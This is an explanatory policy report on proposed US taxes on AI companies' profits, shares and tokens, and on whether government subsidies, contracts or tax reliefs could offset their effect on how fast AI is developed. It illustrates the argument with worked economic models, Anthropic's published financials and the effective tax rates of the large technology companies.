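# State subsidies and national-security backing as offsets to taxes on AI profits

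## What a tax on AI profits would take, and who is proposing one

An AI profits tax is a tax on the profits, rents or equity value of frontier developers, the companies and public bodies that build the most capable AI models. It is added to the ordinary corporate income tax. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed several such taxes, along with taxes on the same companies' sales and data centres. Most sponsors want money for workers displaced by AI, or a public share in the industry's gains. Some people also hope a tax would slow a race in which developers neglect safety to stay ahead of one another.

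Governments also support AI companies with tax reliefs, defence contracts, loans, computing power ("compute") and share purchases. This support may offset a tax on profits by restoring the incentive that the tax removes. A heavy tax on private profits may also push development towards state-financed developers. How likely either outcome is depends first on what a tax would take and from whom.

### Economic rent

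Economic rent is profit above what investors needed to go ahead. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model, and its investors could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk. They will fund the model if they expect at least $110 million back. If it brings in $150 million, the accounting profit is $50 million, of which $10 million is the normal return and $40 million is rent. A 50% tax on the rent takes $20 million and leaves the investors with $130 million, still more than the $110 million they needed.

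In general, if a project costs C, returns R and must earn a rate r, its rent is R − (1 + r)C, and a tax on that rent at rate t leaves (1 − t) times that amount. If t is below 100%, any project with a positive rent before tax still has one after tax, so it remains worth doing. Economists therefore expect a tax on pure rent to leave investment unchanged.

A tax on the whole profit lacks this property. Without tax, a model that brings in $112 million is barely worth building. A 50% tax on its $12 million profit would leave the investors with $106 million, so they would put their money elsewhere. A 50% tax on the rent alone would take $1 million and leave them with $111 million.

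Rent from research is hard to measure because most attempts fail. If ten developers each spend $100 million, knowing that only one will succeed, the winner must bring in $1.1 billion for investors to expect a 10% return. Its accounts will then show a rent of $990 million, although nobody who invested at the start could expect any rent. A 50% tax on that apparent rent takes $495 million. The expected return on each stake falls from $110 million to $60.5 million, and nobody funds the next ten attempts. The government could restore the expected return to $110 million by paying each of the nine losers $55 million, half of its shortfall, but tax systems seldom pay out cash in this way.

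Some of the profit in AI may be economic rent, for example from controlling scarce chips or having customers who cannot easily switch. Some may be the reward for research that could have failed. Company accounts do not separate the two, so a legislator who sets a high tax rate is in effect guessing at the proportion.

### Four kinds of tax

A profits tax applies to what a company has left after costs, so a company without profit owes nothing. An excess profits tax uses the same accounts but exempts profit up to a level defined as normal, such as the company's own past average or a fixed return on its capital. It comes closest in practice to a tax on economic rent, and the revenue it raises depends heavily on how the law sets the normal level.

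A tax paid in shares falls on the company's value, which reflects the profits investors expect over many years. A company can pay it even in a year when it loses money, because it hands over shares instead of cash. A tax on revenue, or on tokens (the small units of text that models process and generate), falls on every sale, whether or not the sale makes money, and customers pay part of it through higher prices.

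These taxes differ in how much they would slow AI. Gordon and Patel's main argument in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* is that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises real money probably does little to slow AI. A tax on the compute that developers use for training discourages training directly, but its base shrinks as training grows more efficient. A tax on a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact, which makes it a good way to share gains but a poor way to slow AI. Gordon and Patel add that today's tax system captures such windfalls badly and that any real revenue may be years away.

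### The American proposals

The most far-reaching bill is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, released its text on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Sanders described it as a tax "not on the profits" but on "something that is far more valuable". The bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models, so it would reach well beyond the specialist laboratories. A company that mixes AI with other business would have 90 days to separate the two, with no shared directors and no credit between them.

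The shares would go into a fund under a seven-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, and Congress could spend up to 5% of their average market value each year. Sanders estimated that the first dividend would be about $1,000 per person, paid from the companies' own dividends, but conceded that many of the companies make no profit. He also wants the votes that come with the shares, so that the public can block developments that would harm it.

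H.R. 10044, a House bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, would tax large AI companies on their sales. The companies would owe either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is greater. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises above that level (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure and care.

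Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill in September that would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The revenue would go to an "AI Horizon Fund" for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. Kelly's office did not give Roll Call an estimate of how much the taxes would raise (*Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026).

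Other proposals target data centres and their electricity use. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would limit the tax benefits of new data centres and add an excise tax, with part of the proceeds set aside for displaced workers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on AI companies based partly on the energy their data centres use. Both would fall on the data centre's owner, which is often a cloud provider rather than the AI developer renting it.

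*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a windfall profits tax as number 23. The catalogue comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. It sets out options for local, state and federal governments and recommends none over the rest.

None of these federal proposals is law. As of 25 September, neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor, and any bill the present Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027. The idea has wider support than the bills. President Trump has spoken of giving the public "pieces" of the AI companies, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on "relevant companies" could help finance a basic income. Taxes also have a procedural advantage over most other AI legislation. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing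 Artificial Intelligence* that the Senate can pass major tax bills by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a supermajority.

### How much profit there is to tax

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed its finances when it prepared to list on the stock market in the autumn of 2026. Its amended prospectus of 2 November shows that third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, and that the company made a profit by some measures but not by others.

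| Anthropic, US$ billion | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Operating result | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Net result | −80.7 | −23.3 |

The half-year figures come from *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), except for the adjusted result in dollars, which comes from *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (Caijing, 2026). The large net losses are mostly a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares, and their value rose with the company's. The adjusted result excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, and gives a margin of 15% for the third quarter.

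Anthropic's operating loss in that quarter came mainly from $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term commitments, which cost far more than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some figures still in circulation predate the amended filing, including the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and adjusted margin of 11% given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026).

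OpenAI's losses are larger. The journalist Ed Zitron made public an audited statement for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts the year's revenue at $13.07 billion, the operating loss at $20.92 billion and the net loss at $60.4 billion. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing, such as Microsoft, currently earn much of the profit in AI, and a tax only on model developers would miss it.

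Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The two statements can both be true, because taxable income is calculated differently from both cash flow and adjusted earnings. For example, adjusted earnings exclude the cost of paying employees in shares, but a company generally deducts that cost from its taxable income when employees receive the shares.

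A company can also lower its tax bill with a loss carryforward, which is a loss from an earlier year that it deducts from later income. Anthropic's operating loss exceeded $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). The loss under tax rules will differ, but suppose it were $8 billion and the company then had a year with $5 billion of taxable income. American law would let it use old losses against up to 80% of that income, or $4 billion. It would pay the 21% corporate rate on the remaining $1 billion, which comes to $210 million instead of $1.05 billion, and still have $4 billion of losses for later years. Full expensing, the deduction of an asset's whole cost in the year of purchase, can add to such losses, and Anthropic has begun planning to buy chips as well as rent them.

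If a new profits tax used ordinary taxable income as its base, companies could deduct these losses, and the tax would raise little for some years. Congress could disallow the deduction, but investors would then pay tax on the good years without relief for the bad ones. Under those conditions, a tax on apparent rent discourages risky research.

An excess profits tax might not do much better. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by October. If the law exempted an 8% return on that capital, the first $11.3 billion of annual profit would be free of the tax. Four quarters like the third would bring an adjusted operating profit of only $9.9 billion, so the company would owe nothing on that measure. Its adjusted net profit was higher, at $3.2 billion for the quarter according to Caijing. Four such quarters would bring $12.7 billion, of which about $1.4 billion would be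 subject to the tax. If the law instead exempted the average profit of past years, almost any profit would count as excess, because Anthropic lost money in those years.

The House bill would raise money immediately. If all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue counted as AI services, the 3% tax would have taken about $509 million. That is a fifth of the quarter's adjusted operating profit and nearly as much as its reported operating loss. Anthropic might have difficulty passing the tax on to customers, since price reductions and discounts had already cut its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

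Sanders's levy would take much more. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a half share would have been worth about $750 billion. For investors to earn 8% a year on that valuation, they would need profits equivalent to $120 billion a year, about twelve times the current rate of adjusted operating profit. Almost all the profits that a tax might reduce are therefore in the future, and the share levy is the only one of these proposals that would take a large part of their value now.

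A levy paid in shares would take no cash, so the company could go on buying compute as before. New money would be no harder to raise if investors believed that the levy would never recur, but if they expected another, they would pay less for shares and the company would have less to spend. Half of the ordinary shares would not give the government control, either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that a single share, which the founders hold through a company of their own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a separate trust can elect a majority of the directors. A government that wanted to use its shares to slow the company down would have to change that structure as well.

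Anthropic could also keep building for some time whatever happens to its profits. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and raised a further $81.3 billion when it listed. But it also has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts seven of the large contracts at $630 billion, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. A tax passed in 2027 would leave those bills in place. It would affect the pace of development mainly through the next round of contracts and what investors are willing to fund.

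People who think a tax would slow AI development say that developers rush because the first to reach a new capability expects extraordinary profits. If a tax reduced those profits, they argue, each developer would have less reason to compromise safety to get ahead of its rivals.

The worry is that governments will offset the tax by supporting AI companies in other ways. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute who opposes public stakes in AI companies, notes that the federal government already buys from these companies and taxes them, and could "even subsidize them". Sanders's bill would forbid bailouts of AI companies from its fund. That ban would not cover defence contracts, federal loans or tax relief, any of which could give back to a developer what the tax took.

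## When public money cancels a tax: the argument and a test

The argument that governments would undo a tax on AI profits has four premises:

1. The tax lowers the return that private developers expect from building AI.
2. Governments replace what those developers lose, or new state-backed developers step in where they pull back.
3. Governments give this backing because of the tax, or give so much anyway that the tax hardly matters.
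4. The developers that receive the backing race at least as hard as the taxed companies would have done.

The weaker conclusion, offset, needs only the first three. Under offset, the same companies carry on at the same pace, so the tax does not slow AI, although it may still raise revenue or give the public a stake. Offset can also be partial, if governments replace only part of the lost incentive. The stronger conclusion, displacement, also needs the fourth. Under displacement, development moves to new state-backed developers and the race speeds up, so a tax meant to slow AI makes matters worse.

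Each step can be disputed. A tax on pure economic rent would not lower the incentive to invest, so the argument applies only to taxes that also reach the normal return or penalise risk. The type of tax matters too. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) rate the danger to innovation as high for a rise in corporation tax and low for a token tax on final consumers, though these ratings are judgments, not measurements.

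State-backed developers might also be more careful than private ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that a cautious public developer can improve the outcome in some circumstances. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that such a project could also make private rivals more cautious.

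### A developer's spending decision

A simple model shows how a tax and state backing interact. A developer spends x on a new model and wins the market with probability p(x). More spending raises the probability, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The winner earns a taxable profit R and receives an untaxed state benefit G. The tax rate is t, and the government pays a share s of the cost. The developer can deduct its own share from taxable income, and z is the present value of the deductions per dollar of that share. z is 1 if the developer can deduct everything at once and has income to deduct it from, and 0 if it can deduct nothing.

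The developer chooses x to maximise

p(x)[(1 − t)R + G] − (1 − s)(1 − tz)x

The first term is the expected gain after tax, and the second is the cost after subsidy and tax relief. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

p′(x)[(1 − t)R + G] = (1 − s)(1 − tz)

The left side is what one more dollar of spending adds to the expected gain. The right side is what that dollar costs the developer. It goes on spending until the two are equal. Dividing the value of winning by the cost of a dollar of spending gives the effective prize:

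E = [(1 − t)R + G] / [(1 − s)(1 − tz)]

The developer stops where p′(x) = 1/E, so a policy that leaves E unchanged also leaves spending unchanged.

Suppose R is $100 billion, G is $20 billion, there is no cost subsidy, and the tax rate rises from 21%, the American corporate rate, to 50%. With no deductions, the effective prize falls from $99 billion (79 + 20) to $70 billion (50 + 20). At the lower rate, the developer keeps spending as long as another billion dollars raises its chance of winning by at least 1.01 percentage points. At the higher rate it needs 1.43 points, so it stops sooner. The government could restore the old incentive by raising G by $29 billion, to $49 billion, or by paying about 29% of the developer's costs, since 70 divided by 0.71 is also about 99.

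Full, usable deductions change the result. The effective prize becomes R + G/(1 − t), which rises from about 125 to 140 as the tax rate goes up, so a higher tax makes the developer spend more. At a 50% rate, each dollar of research costs the developer only 50 cents, because the other half comes off its tax bill. The government also takes half of the profit, which balances its share of the cost, but none of G. If the government taxed G as well, the effective prize would stay at 120 whatever the rate.

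| Effective prize, $ billion | Tax rate 21% | Tax rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No deductions, G taxed | 95 | 60 |
| No deductions, G untaxed | 99 | 70 |
| Deductions worth 75 cents per dollar, G untaxed | 118 | 112 |
| Full deductions, G taxed | 120 | 120 |
| Full deductions, G untaxed | 125 | 140 |

When G is untaxed, a higher tax rate lowers the incentive if z is below R/(R + G), which is 0.83 here, and raises it if z is above. At a discount rate of 10%, a deduction that the developer can use only after two years is worth about 83 cents on the dollar, so that delay makes the tax roughly neutral and a longer one makes it a deterrent.

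### Why deductions matter so much

A tax with full deductions is a cash-flow tax, which economists trace to a 1948 paper by E. Cary Brown. The government taxes money as it comes in and gives relief on money as it goes out, including a cash payment to companies whose costs exceed their income. Suppose investors put $100 million into a model that brings in $150 million. Under a 50% cash-flow tax, the government in effect becomes a silent partner with a half share, refunding $50 million when they invest and taking $75 million when the money comes in. The investors have put in a net $50 million and received $75 million, so they still earn 50%, as they would without the tax.

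*Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources* (Boadway and Keen, 2014) derives the result for a mining company. The tax multiplies every cash flow, positive or negative, by (1 − t). This lowers the company's value, but the choices that maximized its value before the tax still do. The company therefore invests the same amount, extracts at the same rate and closes on the same date as it would without the tax.

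A company can also fund more investment from the same earnings when it can deduct the cost. *Normative Capital Cost Recovery* (2002), an article in the Florida Tax Review, gives the example of an investor with $200 of earnings and a 50% tax rate. If the investment is deductible, the investor can invest all $200 and owe no tax that year. If not, the investor pays $100 in tax and can invest only the remaining $100. The ratio of the first amount to the second is 1/(1 − t), the same factor that multiplies the untaxed benefit in the model.

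The result depends on conditions that governments seldom meet. Boadway and Keen stress that the tax rate must stay constant and that the government must refund losses in full. The government can instead let companies carry losses forward with interest, which has the same present value, but companies must then trust future governments to honour the deduction. *Cashflow Tax for Australia* (2025), from the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, questions whether such refunds would be credible. It also argues that taxes on "rents" may in practice fall on the entrepreneurial returns that drive innovation.

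Norway's petroleum tax is close to a textbook cash-flow tax. According to *Cash-Flow Tax*, an online reference page, it has taken this form since 2022, with a combined rate of 78%. Companies deduct investments immediately, and the state reimburses the tax value of their losses. Investment has continued, although the page cites no formal study of how the tax has affected it.

Without refunds, the tax discourages risky projects, as in the earlier example where only one of ten developers succeeds. Ball and Bowers, in a monograph on Australia's resource rent tax, compare such a tax to a call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price that the holder uses only when doing so is profitable. The government takes a share of successful projects but leaves investors with the losses from failed ones, so the tax favours a safe project over a risky one with the same expected profit.

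### Whether to invest and how much

In the standard theory of business taxation, the marginal effective tax rate affects how much a company invests, and the average effective tax rate affects whether and where it invests. Devereux (2003), in *Measuring Taxes on Income from Capital*, defines the marginal rate using the cost of capital, the lowest return before tax that makes an investment worthwhile. If investors need a 10% return after tax, and a project must earn 12.5% before tax to provide it, the marginal rate is 2.5 divided by 12.5, or 20%.

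The average rate is tax as a share of total profit. Devereux and Griffith (2003), in *Evaluating Tax Policy for Location Decisions*, show that it is a weighted average of the marginal rate and an adjusted version of the rate set in law, with weights that depend on how profitable the project is. Suppose the project in the example earns 50% and the legal rate is 50%. The tax takes 2.5 points of the first 12.5 and half of the other 37.5, or 21.25 points in total, so the average rate is 42.5%, compared with a marginal rate of 20%. The more profitable the project, the closer its average rate comes to the legal rate.

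Under a cash-flow tax the marginal rate is zero, because a project that just earns the required 10% bears no net tax. The project that earns 50% still has an average rate of 40%. This may not matter for a mine, since nobody can move the deposit, but an AI developer can build elsewhere. Bares, Devereux and colleagues (2026) explain in *The impact of the global minimum tax on incentives for business location* that a multinational compares what is left after tax in each country. If a project is worth $100 million in one country and $90 million in another, average rates of 40% and 30% leave $60 million and $63 million, so the company chooses the less productive location.

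Whether AI developers move to another country therefore depends mainly on average tax rates, while how quickly those that stay develop AI depends mainly on marginal rates. State backing can lower either rate. A payment for opening a laboratory in a country lowers the average rate there, and a subsidy on every additional dollar of research lowers the marginal rate.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation with z equal to 1 assumes that the developer can use its deductions even if it fails. A diversified company such as Google can deduct the losses of a failed AI project from its advertising profits. A specialist developer with no other income may never use its deductions. If it has one chance in eight of success, they are worth on average no more than an eighth of their face value, so its situation is close to the case with no deductions. Devereux notes that such a company can face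 a very different cost of capital from one that pays tax every year. The relief American law gives in practice depends on its rules for depreciation, research credits and losses.

How much the tax reduces research spending depends on the shape of p(x), which nobody knows. Suppose the chance of winning is 5% multiplied by the square root of spending in billions of dollars. When the effective prize falls from 99 to 70, the developer halves its spending, from $6.1 billion to $3.1 billion, and its chance of winning falls from 12% to 9%. If the chance is instead x/(x + 1), the same tax cuts spending by only 18%, from $9.0 billion to $7.4 billion, and the chance falls from 90% to 88%.

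Estimates from other industries of how strongly investment responds to tax vary widely. Bares and colleagues report elasticities from about 4 to 14, meaning that investment falls by roughly 4% to 14% for each 1% rise in the cost of capital. These estimates are for ordinary business investment, not AI research. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a study of how to tax AI under monopoly and competition, leaves to future research whether monopoly's possible advantages in spurring AI development outweigh its costs. R is also uncertain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the rent from AI as a bet on future margins, which competition could erode.

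The model also leaves out rivals, whose behaviour can reverse its predictions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Each lab expects some value even if it loses, plus a chance of the prize. A tax that takes the same proportion of both does not change a lab's best choice, because its spending does not enter its payoff and all its possible rewards shrink together.

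A tax that falls on the winner alone has a large effect in Gan's model. In the baseline, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. Cutting only the prize, by two thirds, reduces that share to a quarter, and research falls from 50% of the labs' compute to about 8%. This result depends on how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds. Gan set that number to make the model reproduce an assumed research share of 50%, and did not estimate it from data.

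Bova, Müller and Harack reach a similar result in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* for pledges to give away extreme profits. In their model, a developer can move faster by giving up safety, and how willing it is to do so depends on how much worse losing is than winning. Sharing the winner's profits narrows that gap if the losers also value what the money pays for. If developers don't value it, the pledge reduces the payoffs of winner and losers in the same proportion, and safety does not improve. In these models, a tax can slow developers only by narrowing the gap between first place and the rest or, in the simpler model, by making research a worse use of money.

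### Four questions about state backing

The model suggests four questions to ask of any subsidy, contract or public investment:

- Is it large beside the tax?
- Does it pay for additional or faster development?
- Does it reach the firm that pays the tax?
- Would it have come without the tax?

The size of a benefit is the developer's gain from it, which can be much smaller than the headline sum. A contract worth $20 billion that costs $18 billion to fulfil adds only $2 billion to G, before tax. Most contract income is also taxable. If the benefit is taxed and there are no deductions, raising the tax rate to 50% cuts the effective prize from $95 billion to $60 billion. To restore it, the government would have to raise the developer's profit on state business from $20 billion to almost $90 billion.

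Public money speeds up development only if it raises the return on the next dollar of research or pays for research the developer could not otherwise afford. Suppose a government pays 30% of a developer's first $3 billion in research spending. A developer that already plans to spend $6 billion gains $900 million, but its next dollar of research still costs a full dollar. It can pass the $900 million on to shareholders and leave its research plans unchanged. Without the limit, each additional dollar of research would cost the developer 70 cents.

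If a government backs one company and taxes another, the backing cannot restore the taxed company's incentive, although support for chipmakers or cloud providers may reach AI developers through lower prices. Backing one developer can also change how its rivals behave. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A small subsidy to one of two equal competitors can make a disaster more likely if the difficulty of achieving safety rises fast enough as performance improves. A very large subsidy makes a disaster less likely, because the other developer can no longer compete and the leader can put compute into safety. That result assumes that developers care about whether they win, not how soon.

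Whether the backing would have come anyway is the hardest question to answer, because it requires a comparison with a world without the tax. Suppose the government had always planned to give the developer $49 billion if it won. With no deductions, the effective prize would be $128 billion under a 21% tax and $99 billion under a 50% tax, so the higher tax lowers it by $29 billion. The prize under a 21% tax with a benefit of only $20 billion is also $99 billion, and using that as the comparison would make it look as if public money had cancelled the tax. Backing that comes anyway raises investment both with and without the tax, so it does not undo the difference between them.

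Such backing can still make the tax less important. If G were $1,000 billion at either tax rate, the effective prize would fall from 1,079 to 1,050, or by less than 3%. The tax would then do little to slow the developer, even though no official had responded to it. Offset in the strict sense includes only the backing that the tax caused. If the tax led the government to raise G from $20 billion to $30 billion, the prize would recover from 70 to 80, and the offset would be about a third.

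### Two hard cases

A lump-sum grant is money that a developer receives however much it spends and whether or not it wins. The grant changes neither the prize nor the cost of spending another dollar, so the developer's best level of spending stays the same. Even a grant as large as the tax bill would not restore the pace of development from before the tax.

A grant can, however, determine whether a project happens at all. Suppose that in the square-root example with no deductions, entering the market has a fixed cost of $4 billion. At a 21% tax, the developer expects to gain about $6.1 billion before the fixed cost, so it enters. At 50%, it expects only $3.1 billion and stays out. A $1 billion grant conditional on entry brings it back in but doesn't restore the pace of research, because the developer then spends $3.1 billion on research instead of the original $6.1 billion.

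The answer changes again if the developer is short of finance. An earlier paper by Devereux and Griffith, *The taxation of discrete investment choices*, includes firms with binding financial constraints among those for which the average rate matters. If the developer can raise only $2 billion but would like to spend more at either tax rate, it will spend the full $2 billion in both cases. The tax then slows it only by taking cash it would have put into research, so a lump-sum grant of the same amount can cancel the tax completely. Anthropic's reserves suggest that it was not short of cash in the autumn of 2026, although its spending commitments, which are much larger than its reserves, could change that.

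A contract that pays only for models already built cannot change the decision to build them, because the developer has already spent the money. If the developer did not expect the contract, the payment works like a lump sum and speeds up the next model only if the developer was short of finance.

If developers expect such contracts when they decide what to build, the contracts belong in G. In the example with no deductions, an expected after-tax profit of $29 billion on future government purchases would fully restore the incentive, even if the government never paid for research directly. If developers expected only a one-in-three chance of getting that contract, it would add less than $10 billion to the prize. Evidence of such expectations would be what officials had promised, or regularly bought, before developers committed their money.

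A government that buys only the best model also widens the gap between first place and the rest. In Gan's model, tripling the winner's prize leads each of the three labs to put 95% of its compute into research, the most the model allows.

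## What AI firms pay after depreciation, credits and data-centre tax breaks

A new tax on AI profits would add to a corporate income tax that the largest technology companies pay only in part. A company's net tax burden is the tax it owes after reliefs. The annual effective rate compares one year's tax with that year's profit. A lifetime measure adds up the tax on an investment over all its years in present value, so later payments count for less. The big AI investors now have very low annual rates, but their lifetime burden is higher because much of the relief lets them pay later.

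### The federal reliefs

Full expensing is the most valuable tax relief for data centres. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), the nonpartisan tax staff of the US Congress, the 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment in the first year if they acquired it and put it into service after 19 January 2025. Without the new law, they could generally have deducted only 40% that year, because an earlier version of the relief was being phased out. The committee estimated that the change would reduce revenue by $362.7 billion over ten years. Servers, networking gear and most other equipment qualify. The building does not, so its owner deducts the cost in equal parts over 39 years. Equipment used mainly outside the United States is also excluded, which favours building data centres in the United States.

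The same law restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs. Companies had been spreading those costs over five years since 2022, and they may now also deduct the remainder. *Warren Publishes New Joint Tax Committee Analysis* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) gives the committee's estimate that companies would save $67 billion in 2026 by deducting the costs of research they had already done.

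A deduction lowers taxable income, so at a 21% rate each dollar deducted saves 21 cents, while each dollar of research credit cuts the tax bill by a full dollar. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favours higher corporate taxes, cites an official cost of $22 billion for the corporate research credit in fiscal 2025. Meta's $3.9 billion credit was about a sixth of that. Under one common method, the credit is 14% of qualifying spending above half the company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research therefore earns 14 cents now but raises the threshold for the next three years, reducing later credits by about 7 cents in total.

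Meta has claimed the credit on equipment for its AI data centres. ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* criticises the practice, and senators have asked the company to justify it. Meta answers that the facilities require real experimentation, according to *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026). If the tax authorities accept that, the credit will subsidise computing capacity as well as research staff.

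Companies also deduct pay in shares. Suppose a company grants an employee shares worth $10 million, and they are worth $50 million when the employee receives them. The company records a cost of $10 million in its accounts but deducts $50 million from its taxable income. The extra $40 million deduction saves it $8.4 million in tax. The employee owes income tax on the full $50 million, so the gain is still taxed, but the company's tax rate falls. This relief grows with the share price and has little to do with how much the company builds.

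Congress created a minimum tax in 2022 to limit such savings. It applies to corporations with average profits above $1 billion and takes 15% of the profit they report to shareholders, with exceptions that include full expensing. *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) found no apparent effect from the tax on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla in 2025. Meta did expect it to cut the company's savings under the 2025 law by about $16 billion, but the Treasury has since proposed a rule that could restore most of that amount.

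### What the large companies paid for 2025

Microsoft had the largest tax break for 2025, at $18.7 billion, according to ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). Alphabet came next with $18.4 billion and Amazon third with $17.4 billion, while Meta saved $13.7 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia $6.8 billion. The sixth company is the bank JPMorgan Chase.

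ITEP calculates a company's tax break by taking 21% of the US pre-tax profit in its annual report and subtracting its federal income tax for the year. Microsoft's US profit was $100.9 billion, so tax at the full rate would have been about $21.2 billion. It paid about $2.4 billion, or 2.4%. ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, a tracker that the group keeps up to date, gives the rates and the main reliefs. Its totals for three of the companies are slightly higher than the August figures.

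| 2025, US$ billion | US profit | Effective rate | Depreciation | Research deductions | Research credit | Stock pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100.9 | 2.4% | 12.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | – |
| Alphabet | 144.4 | 7.9% | 3.3 | – | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 1.4% | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Meta | 79.4 | 3.6% | 4.9 | 12.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

A dash means the tracker lists no figure. Alphabet also saved $3.9 billion through a lower tax rate on income from foreign sales of products based on patents and similar assets. Nvidia is not among the five companies the tracker profiles. Meta's reliefs add up to more than its total tax break because, as Wamhoff and Gardner note, companies also report items that raise their tax.

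The four companies in the table together paid about 4.3% of their US profits in tax. ITEP's *Corporate America Paid Less Than Ever in 2025* found an average of 10.4% for 706 profitable corporations, the lowest in more than 40 years of such studies. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that corporate tax payments are dropping while profits soar, partly because companies are writing off AI spending on chips, data centres and power supplies.

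### Tax deferred and tax forgiven

Defenders of these rules object that ITEP counts delayed tax as avoided tax, since a company that deducts the cost of a server this year cannot deduct it again next year. Depreciation and research deductions make up about two thirds of the reliefs the tracker lists for the four companies (about $45 billion of $68 billion). These deductions mostly delay tax, while the research credit, the stock deduction and the lower rate on foreign sales reduce it permanently.

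To see how much a delay in tax is worth, suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of servers, pays tax at 21% and discounts future money at 8% a year. With full expensing, it saves $2.1 billion at once. The ordinary schedule for computers spreads the deductions over five years, which fall across six tax years because the law treats the equipment as bought midway through the first. The company deducts 20% of the cost in the first year and 40% of the remaining value each year after that, then switches to equal instalments once they give at least as much.

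| Tax year | Deduction, $ million | Tax saved at 21% | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 420 | 420 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 672 | 622 |
| 3 | 1,920 | 403 | 346 |
| 4 | 1,152 | 242 | 192 |
| 5 | 1,152 | 242 | 178 |
| 6 | 576 | 121 | 82 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,100 | 1,840 |

Both methods eventually save the company $2.1 billion in tax, but the savings under the ordinary schedule are worth only $1.84 billion today. Full expensing therefore gains the company about $260 million, or 2.6% of the price of the servers. In the first year, the company pays $1.68 billion less tax with full expensing than it would under the schedule. An annual effective tax rate reflects that whole reduction, but only about 15% of it is a lasting benefit.

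At a 50% tax rate, full expensing saves $5 billion at once, while the ordinary schedule saves $4.38 billion in present value. The gain from expensing rises by $360 million, to about $620 million, without Congress having to vote for the extra relief. A higher tax rate makes each deduction more valuable, which increases the benefit of taking it early.

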